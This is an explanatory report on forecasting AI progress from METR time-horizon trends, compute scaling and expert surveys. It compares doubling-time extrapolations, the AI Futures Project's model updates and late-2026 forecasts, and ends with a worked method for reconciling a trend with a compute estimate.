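METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. Time horizons across AI models have doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

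To extrapolate, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours in February 2026. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | At 80% success |
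|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | June 2029 |

The starting point is uncertain too. With the 89-day doubling time, the interval for Opus 4.6 alone puts the first date anywhere from June 2026 to April 2027. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the fastest rate, that would shift the date by three and a half months.

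A constant doubling time may also be the wrong model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started at the bottom of this easy stretch, which makes the trend since 2023 look steeper. The easy stretch doesn't explain the most recent growth, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and the horizon still doubled about every 97 days from there to Opus 4.6.

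### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares results on them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that by September 2026 the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. On OpenAI's research tasks, the horizon was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

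The first of those numbers was reconstructed from a general index of benchmark scores and is far above what METR's tasks could measure. The second is easier to check, using OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. With the March rates (23% and 13%), a logistic curve through the middle of each band crosses 80% at about 13 minutes and 50% at about 50 minutes. With the October rates (46% and 35%), it crosses 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at about 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon on real work doubled roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

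Both 80% figures lie well outside the measured bands, and researchers may have changed what they delegate. Some of their tasks may also be impossible as stated. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, a forecaster who needs reliable work in an ordinary office should expect a later date than METR's trend gives.

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on such work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the models' judgment is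 improving too. METR doesn't expect to establish a trend for it easily.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but the 90% horizon on the same tasks will be hours or days.

### Task length against training compute

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's 50% horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The fitted horizon is proportional to C^0.694, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long.

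The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicts the horizon better than compute does. Newer models also have better algorithms, and the analysis can't separate their effect from that of compute. For example, Qwen2 72B was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks. The data leave out o1, o3 and other reasoning models whose training compute Epoch AI had not estimated. When the fit includes only the four GPT models with figures for both compute and horizon, ten times the compute goes with tasks 3.2 times as long.

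On the line, 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to 2.5 calendar months, or about 1,800 hours, so a working month corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it will reach that level in 2029, one to two years later than METR's trend suggests.

The line was fitted without Grok 4 but predicts its horizon well, giving 1.9 hours against a measured 1 hour 50 minutes. It fails for Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon would need 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP on this line, 14 times the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

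The two forecasts differ in their growth rates. On this line, fivefold compute growth a year gives a doubling every 227 days, close to METR's long-run 196 days. A doubling every 89 days would require 60-fold growth a year. Something other than total training compute has sped up since 2024, most likely reinforcement learning, which developers scaled up from a small base. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute and can't keep growing so fast.

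*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, if effective compute had been growing only threefold a year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe as a lasting rate. A one-off jump, or training data that suits this code especially well, seems more plausible. Either would bring forecast automation dates forward without raising the growth rate of effective compute in later years.

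### How the AI Futures Project uses the trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines the time-horizon trend with a compute forecast. Its model from early 2026 starts with a guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It uses METR's data to estimate the effective compute at which AI models should reach that horizon, then projects when developers will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up research. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the project adopted METR's new task set and added recent models.

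A forecast based on time-horizon trends is especially sensitive to whether each doubling is as hard as the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter, out of 33, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A simplified calculation in calendar time shows why. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling takes 131 days, and the target is a task of 100 working years, which is 14 doublings away.

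| Each doubling takes | Date for 100-year tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Late 2028 |
| The same time | Early 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | Early 2036 |

For one-month tasks, the same changes move the date by only two or three months either way. Extrapolating a trend works well for a few doublings but poorly for fourteen.

In August 2026 the project shifted most of its weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The excess over 1 seems to grow exponentially. Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. A target uplift is less arbitrary than a target time horizon, but the estimate of current uplift relies heavily on employees'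 reports of their own productivity.

The November update changed the forecast again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then discarded the model's simulated futures that didn't match this speed-up, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining ones was February 2027.

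Filtering out nearly all of a model's runs leaves the most extreme ones. This is sound if the model is right and the world is unusual, but it could mislead if the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the model had missed. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The project's simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the filter, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

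### What surveys predicted and what happened

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. Enough time has passed to score several of their answers.

| Task | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Language models could do it by 2021 |
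| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Language models could do it by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025; the best human score was 90 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI systems were doing so in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still slower at the end of 2025 |
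| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | No robot could by the end of 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were too late for tasks done on computers and too early for physical tasks. They were off by one to three years for poker, code and essays, and by 25 years or more for mathematics, although the survey's wording for theorems also required the machine to choose what to prove, which is harder to judge.

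The mathematics rows make the forecasts look less accurate than they were overall. In 2026, nobody can score a forecast for 2050 unless the event came early, so the list includes events that came early and leaves out forecasts that may still prove right or too optimistic, such as the same survey's forecasts of an AI-written bestseller in 2049 and an AI surgeon in 2053. Of the five tasks in the table with forecast dates up to 2026, three came early and two were late.

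Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this problem because every one gets an answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One question can't establish a bias, but this result is consistent with the survey results on mathematics.

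Forecasts made by extending trends have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt revisits his arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

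A forecaster can more safely use the record of past forecasts to widen a range than to shift it. The record supports moving a survey date earlier for digital work with answers that a computer can check, and later for physical work. For work that depends on judgment, too few forecasts have been scored to tell whether the date should move.

### The range of views in late 2026

The forecasts from November 2026 still differ by more than a decade. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their biggest reason is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on evidence that Anthropic had METR redact.

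The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier forecasters were furthest off on mathematics, but it is also the field where machines can most easily check their own work. His 2030 date therefore depends on the same methods working in fields where checking is harder.

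In a debate with other researchers on Patel's podcast on November 27, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median for full automation was 2040. He had earlier written that automated researchers would still need far more computing power for their experiments, so software alone couldn't accelerate research. In METR's eight-parameter model, 99% of AI research and development is automated in about 2032, between those two dates.

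The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events, and a company can automate its research long before anyone automates plumbing. Most of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how much AI speeds up its own development. Lifland and colleagues think it already does so a great deal, while Erdil expects shortages of other inputs to hold that development back.

### When the compute estimate and the trend disagree

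Suppose the bridge engineers estimate from compute that a model will become cost-effective in 2031. METR's tasks include no bridges, so the engineers test each year's best model on the same footage. The best model handles 60% of bridges correctly in early 2026 and 75% in early 2027 (invented figures). On the logistic scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), that is a rise from 0.41 to 1.10, or 0.69 a year. The 99% standard is at 4.60, which the models would reach five years later at that rate, in early 2032. This is close enough to the compute estimate. If the trend had pointed to 2028 or 2040, the engineers could work through the following steps.

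1. Put both dates on the same event. A 50% horizon on tidy tasks and a cost-effective system at 99% can be years apart with no real disagreement.
2. Compare the growth rates. If the compute estimate uses old figures for spending or algorithms, as Cotra's did, update them before changing the requirement.
3. If the trend is earlier, treat the compute date as an upper bound. A cheaper route may have appeared, and the trend should then set the central date, provided that whatever drives it can continue.
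4. If the trend is later, look for an input that the estimate left out, such as marked-up footage, reliability or the cost of checking. More compute won't bring the date forward until someone supplies it.
5. Give the trend more weight for the next few doublings and less beyond the range anyone has measured. Combine the probabilities for each year instead of averaging the dates. If the trend gives an 80% chance by 2030 and the compute estimate gives 30%, equal weights give 55%.
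6. Write down a result that would separate the two forecasts within a year. For the engineers, a trend that reaches 99% in early 2028 requires about 95% at the midpoint in mid-2027, while the 2032 trend gives about 81%. One more round of tests would distinguish them.
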